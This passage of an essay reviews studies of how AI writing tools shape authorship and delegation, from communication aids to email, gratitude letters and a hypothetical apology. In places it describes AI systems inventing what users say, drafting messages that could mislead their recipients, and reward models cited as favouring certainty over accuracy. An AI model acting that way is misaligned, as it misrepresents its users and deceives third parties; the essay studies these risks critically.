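A SpeakFaster user has a sentence in mind before the AI suggests anything. If Helen typed the initials "ichsmsaida", the model couldn't turn her admission into "work kept me away", because those words don't match the initials. It might offer "I could have skipped my shift and I didn't ask", which is wrong by one word and means something else, but she could check it against the sentence she had in mind.

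That safeguard disappears when the AI proposes what to say. Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, imagine a device that listens to the other speaker and answers by itself. They simulated one with ChatGPT, which produced cheerful replies about the rain and a pub crawl on Friday. None of this came from a user, who might dislike pubs. In a second test, they gave it a list of interests, including Marvel comics and Manchester City, and it made small talk about them. A carer who wrote such a list for someone could get their interests wrong.

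Griffiths and colleagues compare this with facilitated communication, a discredited technique in which a helper steadies the hand of a person who doesn't speak while they point to letters. Families believed they were hearing from a relative for the first time, but controlled tests showed that the messages were overwhelmingly the helper's. As Griffiths and colleagues say, the comparison doesn't apply to every device with a language model. A user who reads three suggestions and rejects two is plainly choosing. The comparison applies when the user can't understand the message or can't easily refuse it, and Frisch and colleagues expect people to accept longer predictions as they tire.

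Researchers could borrow the test that exposed facilitated communication. They could show the user a picture that the AI has no information about, ask what it shows, and check whether the answer matches the picture or is only plausible.

AI help that restores a paralysed adult's ability to communicate could keep a child who is still learning language from developing that ability, because the child may not yet have a finished thought for the device to express. Griffiths and colleagues describe a therapist who uses a photograph to help a child tell a story. The child selects "nervous", then "me", then "Mom", and the therapist asks another question each time. An AI could turn "nervous" into a fluent adult sentence at once, but the child would miss the chance to work out what they thought.

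Training a model on the user's own words helps with style but doesn't settle whether the user or the model is speaking. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) describes how Weinberg, the lead author, used such a model. He has used typed text to talk for over a decade, usually by showing people his phone. He logged 19,764 of his messages over seven months, trained a model on most of them and used it for three months. It picked up his mix of English and Argentine Spanish, and in one message about his research he typed only 8 of the 25 words. It also completed his family history after a couple of words, and brought up his religious background with people at work. He rejected all 130 suggestions when he was at an airport, late for a flight.

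He began changing what he said before the model existed, because he knew it would be trained on his messages. He swore less, held back dark jokes, and once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. He also kept offensive messages out of the training data because he didn't trust the model to be rude only when it was appropriate, so the model became a politer version of him. During one conversation he accepted a phrase about analysing themes that he hadn't intended to say, because it was accurate and useful. He counted this as a gain, and it may well have been, but he was applying the same easy test that Bhat and colleagues saw their writers apply, which was whether they agreed with the suggestion.

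He accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, or about one in 43. He averaged 41.7 words a minute with suggestions and 31.4 without. The gain varied widely, and Weinberg and colleagues call it marginal. Yet because people could see the suggestions on his screen, a friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

The friend's doubt was nearly always misplaced. *Let's look before we leap*, a paper from AssistiveWare, a company that makes communication apps, reports that professionals worry about AI inventing what users say, while users also worry that people will unfairly judge that the words aren't their own. Such a suspicion might spoil one apology for Helen, but someone who says everything through a device could face it in every conversation, even when they chose each word.

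## Design choices that raise or lower delegation

How much of a message people let AI write depends partly on what the software offers first. If Helen opens an app with a large button marked "Write it for me", she will probably press it. If the app first asks what she wants Colin to know, she has to think about her shift before she gets any help.

The button is an example of co-writing, in which the AI contributes words. The question is an example of scaffolding, in which the AI asks questions or gives prompts and the person writes every word. Designers also decide how long each suggestion is, when it appears, who writes first, and how easily people can copy or send the result.

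Researchers have tested most of these choices, though seldom one at a time. Some measured delegation directly, for example by counting how many words of the final text came from the AI. Others only asked people how much of the writing felt like theirs. These measures can give different results. Baumler's participants thought their edited drafts sounded like them, but computer analysis showed that the style was still mostly the AI's.

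### A sentence or a whole message

The best-known comparison of suggestion sizes is *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-3. In the study, 120 Americans played a legislator's staff and answered three emails from the public. A third had no AI, a third could type "@" to see five possible sentences, and a third could press a button for a full draft. Other people then rated how helpful the replies were.

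| | No AI | Sentence suggestions | Full draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes for three emails | 16.4 | 15.8 | 8.5 |
| Share of the text from the AI | None | 51% | 76% |
| Words per reply | 115.8 | 90.5 | 88.0 |
| Helpfulness to readers (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

People given full AI drafts mostly edited them instead of planning their own text. They sent 31 of the 120 replies unedited and discarded the draft only twice. They were more satisfied than people given sentence suggestions, but felt less strongly that they had written the emails. The AI's share of the text directly measures delegation, while the weaker sense of authorship is self-reported.

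People who used sentence suggestions saved almost no time, because they still had to plan the email and choose between options. Yet they took half of their text from the AI, even though suggestions appeared only when they asked for them.

The comparison is a little unfair to short suggestions. GPT-3 had the whole incoming email as context for a full draft but much less context for a suggested sentence, and a length limit could cut the sentence off midway. People may have used less of the AI's text when it suggested sentences partly because those suggestions were worse. The experiment also didn't test single-word suggestions, although Fu and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that even moving from words to phrases changes how people write.

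The people who had full drafts were keen to use them to answer their own emails, but were less comfortable with their legislators using the same system to reply to them.

### Choosing what to answer

A tool can also offer to word a reply while leaving people to decide what to answer. In *Content-Driven Local Response*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) built a phone email app that keeps the incoming message on the screen. Users tap a sentence they want to answer, then type a reply in a box beneath it or pick one of six suggestions (two accepting, two declining and two neutral). A second screen joins the answers into one email, which the AI will polish if the user asks.

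In the experiment, 126 people each answered three emails with this design, three with a tool that wrote full replies, and three without AI.

| | No AI | Chosen sentences | Full reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per email | 3.20 | 2.95 | 2.03 |
| Keystrokes per email | 322 | 175 | 147 |

The researchers measured delegation by logging what people did. People who chose which sentences in an email to answer left most of the wording to the AI. They tapped about 30 per cent of the sentences in each email, and when they answered one, they accepted a suggestion 83 per cent of the time. They typed little more than people given full replies, but took nearly as long as they did without AI.

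That is a sensible way to split the work of answering a lunch invitation. With Colin's text, Helen could tap "Hope work was ok" and get a range of answers, not just the cheerful ones that smart replies tend to offer. None of them could mention that she might have swapped her shift, because the model wouldn't have that information. But she would at least see his sentence as she answered it.

The experiment doesn't show how the design would affect the harder decision Helen faces, which is what to admit. The researchers told participants what to say, for example that they couldn't make the date of a school reunion.

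### Words or questions

The largest recent comparison of co-writing and scaffolding, *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026), concerned gratitude rather than remorse. In the study, 401 people wrote for at least 15 minutes with Ami, an assistant that ran on GPT-4o. About half wrote a letter to thank a particular person, and the others wrote a private reflection on what they were grateful for. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to co-writing or scaffolding, which made four groups of 92 to 107 people.

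With co-writing, Ami completed people's sentences. After "Dear Baba, I just wanted to start off by saying", it offered "thank you for always being there for me". With scaffolding, it asked questions, such as how a friendship had enriched a hobby, but added nothing to the text.

The table shows how people rated the experience. The numbers are partial eta squared, the share of the variation in a rating that one factor accounts for once the others are set aside. A value of 0.024, or 2.4 per cent, is a small effect.

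| Rating | Co-writing or scaffolding | Letter or reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Overall experience | Co-writing higher (0.024) | No clear difference (0.002) |
| Usability | Co-writing higher (0.023) | No clear difference (under 0.001) |
| Ownership, on a slider from "me" to "AI" | Scaffolding higher (0.020) | No clear difference (0.003) |
| Ownership, on a separate scale | No clear difference (0.002) | No clear difference (0.001) |
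| Control, on a slider | No clear difference (0.007) | No clear difference (0.003) |
| Control, on a separate scale | No clear difference (0.003) | Letter higher (0.016) |
| Who led the writing, on a slider | No clear difference (0.006) | No clear difference (0.002) |
| Text matches what I meant | No clear difference (under 0.001) | Letter higher (0.014) |

Co-writing was easier to use. Scaffolding left people feeling that more of the text was theirs, but only on one of the two measures of ownership, a slider. The difference on the slider was clear only for private reflections, where people with scaffolding placed themselves about 22 points closer to "me". For letters, the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that scaffolding questions protect ownership is therefore weaker for a message to another person, such as the one Helen has to write, than the overall result suggests.

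Besides being convenient, co-writing raised the balance of people's positive over negative feelings by 0.8 to 1.6 points on a scale from −24 to 24, while scaffolding didn't raise it. Life satisfaction, on a scale from 5 to 35, rose in all four groups, by 1.7 to 2.2 points for reflections and 0.8 to 1.2 for letters. Gratitude and the feeling of being uplifted by other people's goodness also rose about equally in all four groups. The researchers ran many tests without correcting for their number, so one or two of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

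There was no group without AI, so we can't tell whether either kind of help was better than none. The improvements may come from writing about gratitude for 15 minutes.

Bui and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how much each text revealed, and the kind of help people had made no difference to the ratings. With every kind of help, letters revealed more feelings than reflections did, and reflections revealed more personal thoughts. But the letters averaged 2.84 out of 3 for feelings, so asking people questions could hardly have raised that score.

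Among people who had the co-writing feature, those who accepted a larger share of Ami's suggestions felt less ownership of the writing, less control over it and less in charge of it. The correlations ranged from −0.24 to −0.43, with the strongest for the ownership slider. People who accepted more also rated the experience slightly better (correlation 0.22), but their well-being didn't improve detectably more than that of people who accepted less.

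These are correlations, so they don't show that accepting suggestions reduced people's sense of control. Someone who cares little about the letter may accept more suggestions and feel less attached to the result. People used the slider to rate how much of the text was the AI's, and those who accepted more suggestions may have attributed more to the AI partly because it had written more of their text.

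The acceptance rate measures delegation only partially, because it doesn't show how much of each finished text came from the AI. People accepted only 12 per cent of the suggestions in letters and 18 per cent in reflections.

### When help appears

The two kinds of help in the gratitude experiment also differed in timing. Ami offered words after a pause of about one second and questions after 20 seconds, unless the writer asked sooner. Timing may therefore explain some of the apparent difference between words and questions.

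Early help seems more likely to interrupt people's thinking. About 13 per cent of people with co-writing complained that suggestions broke their train of thought, compared with 6 per cent of those with scaffolding. One wrote, "I had something on my mind, then boom," and said they were then reading Ami's version. Bhat and colleagues saw similar interruptions when suggestions appeared just as people were trying to remember something.

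Late help is easier to miss. Some people with scaffolding got so absorbed in writing that they never needed it, which isn't really a failure. Others found Ami offline or saw error messages. These faults were somewhat less common with co-writing, and they may have lowered scaffolding's usability ratings. Questions can also interrupt writing. One participant paused to read a question, and the pause triggered another question, until "it would snowball".

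So far, we have complaints about interruptions but no measurement of whether showing suggestions after a longer delay makes people delegate less. It probably would, because people would more often finish a sentence themselves before seeing a suggestion. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same suggestions and varying only the delay.

### Six kinds of friction

Design friction is effort added to a product on purpose so that people think before they act. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six versions of it on 24 people. Each person wrote eight texts of 50 to 80 words on subjects such as nuclear power: one with each version, one with an ordinary chatbot and one alone. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they felt that each text was theirs.

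| Design | What it does | Ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Answers at once | 2.00 |
| Hold Reveal | Shows the answer only while the user holds down four keys | 3.00 |
| User Echo | Makes the user write a tentative answer first | 3.04 |
| Timer Lockout | Shows the answer for 15 seconds at a time and blocks copying | 3.21 |
| Less is More | Gives one sentence per turn | 3.38 |
| Think Multiplier | Requires at least 20 words and returns about half as many as the user wrote | 3.92 |
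| Elenchus | Only asks questions | 4.25 |
| Writing alone | No AI | 4.71 |

The design that only asked questions produced results closest to those of writing alone, which supports scaffolding more strongly than the gratitude experiment did. However, the ordinary chatbot in this comparison would write the whole text, while Ami only finished sentences.

Chen and Gero didn't report how much of each text came from the AI, so ownership here refers only to what people felt. They also tested memory by asking people to reproduce what they had written, after some arithmetic to clear their heads. People recalled 88 per cent of what they wrote alone, 38 per cent of what they wrote with the ordinary chatbot and about 78 per cent of what they wrote with Elenchus. All the frictions except User Echo clearly improved recall. Better recall is indirect evidence that people did more of the work. It would also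 matter to Helen if Colin mentioned something in her apology a week later.

All six frictions made the task harder and slower than using the ordinary chatbot, and on average each took longer than writing alone. Helen's apology needs to be about as long as these texts, so she might finish sooner by writing to Colin herself than by using any of these designs. The extra time is worthwhile only if it helps her work out what to say.

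Some of the friction was just a nuisance. Holding down four keys occupies both hands, so people couldn't scroll, let alone copy. One participant said the timer left them dealing with the "sudden loss of info" instead of developing their ideas. But making text hard to copy did discourage some people from using the AI's text, including another participant who said of the timer, "I just wrote it myself."

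People also got around the rules. One met the 20-word minimum by typing strings of repeated letters, and another padded prompts with the AI's earlier answers. They did this in a supervised session of about an hour, where they had agreed to use the designs. At home, Helen could avoid the rules in seconds by opening a different chatbot.

### Who writes first

User Echo made people give their own view before the AI answered. The AI then built on that view in fairly complete prose, which they could copy. This raised ownership ratings only slightly, and people's memory of the text was not clearly better than with the ordinary chatbot. But in interviews afterwards, people named User Echo more often than almost any other friction as the design that made the writing feel like theirs. They liked having to give their own view first.

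In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied whether the person or the AI writes first, in a setting closer to Helen's. Their tool helps people reply to distressed strangers in online mental health communities. A "Generate" button drafts a reply, and an "Improve" button suggests changes to the text in the box. The researchers interviewed 15 people who tried both buttons on a copy of Reddit.

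People who wrote first and then asked the AI for improvements tended to describe a collaboration, and one called it "about a 50-50 effort". Those who started from an AI draft were more likely to feel that they were cleaning up after the AI. One of them said it would have worked better to write first and have the AI improve the text.

Kim and colleagues concluded that people's sense of ownership depended on who began and directed the writing rather than on how much text the AI supplied. The interviews make that plausible but can't establish it, because they recorded how people felt but not how much of each reply the AI wrote. People who write first may also end up with less AI text, which alone could explain why they feel more ownership.

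User Echo and the interviews together suggest that writing before the AI does protects people only if the AI then leaves most of their text alone. Helen could type "I could of swapped my shift" and still lose that wording if the AI treats her message as notes for a better one.

PeerPen limits that risk by splitting its improvements into separate edits. It strikes out the old words in red, shows the new ones in green, and changes nothing until the user accepts each edit. Helen would see "I didn't ask" crossed out before it disappeared. Participants valued being able to accept some edits and ignore others, but nobody has tested whether this makes people delegate less than a single "accept all" button would. The display doesn't explain the reason for each edit, and some people had trouble working out which sentence a suggestion referred to.

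Approving a whole message is a weaker safeguard. The doctors in Biro's simulation had to send every reply themselves and still missed most of the errors. An agent that requires Helen to tap to approve a message gives her no more reason to notice what is missing. A better prompt might pick out the claims that only she can confirm. For example, it could show the line "Work kept me away" followed by "Is that the whole reason?" None of the experiments covered here tested this kind of prompt.

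For some people, the main obstacle is starting from a blank box. Several of PeerPen's testers had read posts in online communities for years but rarely replied because they feared saying the wrong thing. A draft made them more willing to try. One of them also worried that when a reply is so easy to generate, the writer doesn't think about how the other person feels. She said she would use the tool with an anonymous stranger but not with someone she knew.

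### Showing people how much they borrow

A tool can show people how much of its help they have used, instead of making that help harder to get. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), 47 people read a short story and wrote two responses to it, one of them with an AI suggestion on the screen. The suggestion was a full answer for an analytical question and a list of points for a creative one.

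Welzel and Vincent then measured how much each response overlapped with the AI's text. They divided the number of different words that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. People who had never seen the AI's text provided a baseline, since anyone writing about the same story will use some of the same words. Seeing a full answer raised the overlap from 10.4 to 12.8 per cent. Seeing the list of points raised it from 8.2 to 8.7 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance.

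This measured influence suggests that people borrow less wording from an outline than from finished prose. But each kind of help came with a different task, so the task may explain the difference. Counting words also mostly misses the ideas that an outline supplies. A list that began "explain that you had to work" would mislead Helen about as much as a full draft would.

The researchers next built an editor with bars at the side that rise as a text becomes more like the AI output the writer has consulted. Four students tried it. One noticed a bar jump when they pasted something in, and another rewrote sentences to push the bars down. A third, after looking at the bars, decided they "could rely more on it". All four students reported awareness, but the study didn't measure whether anyone delegated less.

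The bars would be an odd guide to whether Helen's message misleads Colin. They would rise if she pasted in "I'm so sorry for your loss", a harmless phrase that she means. Rewording "work kept me away" as "I was stuck at work" would lower them, even though Colin would be just as misled.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of telling people about an AI's supposed values before they wrote with it. In the study, 149 Indians and Americans wrote two short pieces with autocomplete, on subjects such as a favourite food or a request for two weeks' leave. Some first saw a chart of the AI's values, such as the importance of family, work and religion. The researchers made the chart from GPT-4o's answers to survey questions.

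Delegation here means the AI's share of the characters in the final text. It was 36 per cent for people who saw no chart and 24 per cent for people who saw the chart and went straight on to write. Two other groups answered questions about their own values first, and one of these saw the comparison. Their shares were also lower than 36 per cent, but not by enough to rule out chance. The headline figure of a 20 per cent reduction averages these two groups and the group that went straight from the chart to writing.

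The test behind the clear result appears to have counted each person's two texts as if different people had written them, which makes a difference seem more certain than it is. The chart also may not have described the suggestions people got, since Gao and colleagues found that most of them had nothing to do with the values shown. Perhaps any reminder that the suggested words come from a source with a point of view makes people write a bit more themselves.

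People who use fewer of the AI's words may still be influenced by its ideas, though. Even people who accepted none of a slanted autocomplete's suggestions shifted towards the view it promoted.

### Why companies prefer easy help

Most of these results give companies a reason to choose the design that is easier for users. People found co-writing more usable than questions, preferred full drafts to single sentences, and were frustrated by every kind of friction. Claude conversations in which people delegated a lot received more approval than usual. A company that tests two versions and keeps the one users rate higher will tend to choose the one that writes the message for them.

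Counting accepted suggestions as a success would also encourage delegation. Bui and colleagues warn designers against it because accepting suggestions is linked to a weaker sense of control. But companies can count accepted suggestions more easily than apologies that people would have written better alone.

Training can add to this pressure. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which the models that score replies rewarded certainty over accuracy. If people compare single replies, a question such as "Could you have got the day off?" also looks less helpful than a finished apology, because its benefit comes only after Helen has answered. This second point is an inference, and the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested showed no clear bias towards taking over.

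Companies sell friction when customers ask for it. In July 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a study mode that works through problems step by step instead of just answering. Chen and Gero cite it as a sign of demand for friction, and many of their participants wanted friction they could switch on and off. But someone avoiding a painful apology has a reason to leave it off, unlike a student who wants to be ready for an exam.

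### The developers' own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for their models' behavior that address dependence. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. Anthropic accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, Claude needn't teach programming to someone who just wants working code.

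In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on users' ties to the wider world to the Model Spec, its rules for the assistant. The section discourages the assistant from behaving in ways that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on it. That fits someone who prefers the chatbot's company to Colin's better than it fits Helen, who only wants its words to help her keep a friend.

Anthropic's test fits her case better, but a nine-word request doesn't show whether she would endorse a full script on reflection. Finding out would mean asking her, which would add a small friction.

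The constitution's honesty rules apply to what Claude sincerely asserts. They exempt persuasive writing and role-play that a user has set up, and a draft in Helen's voice seems to be exempt too. But Anthropic also wants Claude to be considerate towards people who aren't giving it instructions, such as the other side in a negotiation. Colin is one of those people, so there is a case for Claude to tell Helen when a sentence might mislead him.

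Rules like these describe how a company wants its models to behave, and only usage data can show whether they do. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations from December 2025, a month before Anthropic released the constitution, so their data can't show whether the constitution led Claude to supply fewer scripts.

### Helen's apology under two designs

Suppose Helen opens an app built for speed with ten minutes of her break left. She types her nine words, picks "heartfelt" from a list of tones, and reads and sends the app's four paragraphs, all within two minutes. Colin learns that work kept her away, and Helen would probably give the app a five-star rating.

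Suppose she opens an app built on the other choices. Instead of drafting a message yet, it prompts her for what she wants Colin to know about why she wasn't there. She types "had a shift", stops because that isn't the whole reason, then adds "could of swapped, didnt ask". When it prompts her for what she remembers about his mother, she writes about the tea on Thursdays. She then writes the message herself.

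She writes four sentences. The app marks "could of" as a mistake and suggests adding "I'm heartbroken". She accepts the correction and ignores the suggestion. Before she sends the message, the app shows her the one statement only she can vouch for, that she could have swapped the shift, and asks whether to keep it. She hesitates, keeps it and sends the message just as her break ends.

The second app doesn't guarantee any of this. Helen could answer its first question with "had work" and continue, and no question could reveal that she was leaving something out. The app would also work poorly for Marta, who knows what she wants to say and needs it in English, and even worse for a man who types with his eyes. Both should be able to skip the questions, but that would let Helen skip them too.

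She might also give up. The questions are hardest when she most wants to avoid them, and she has already put this off for three days. If she closes the app, she may switch to the faster one, or go back to work and say nothing to Colin for another day. He might prefer the four paragraphs to more silence.
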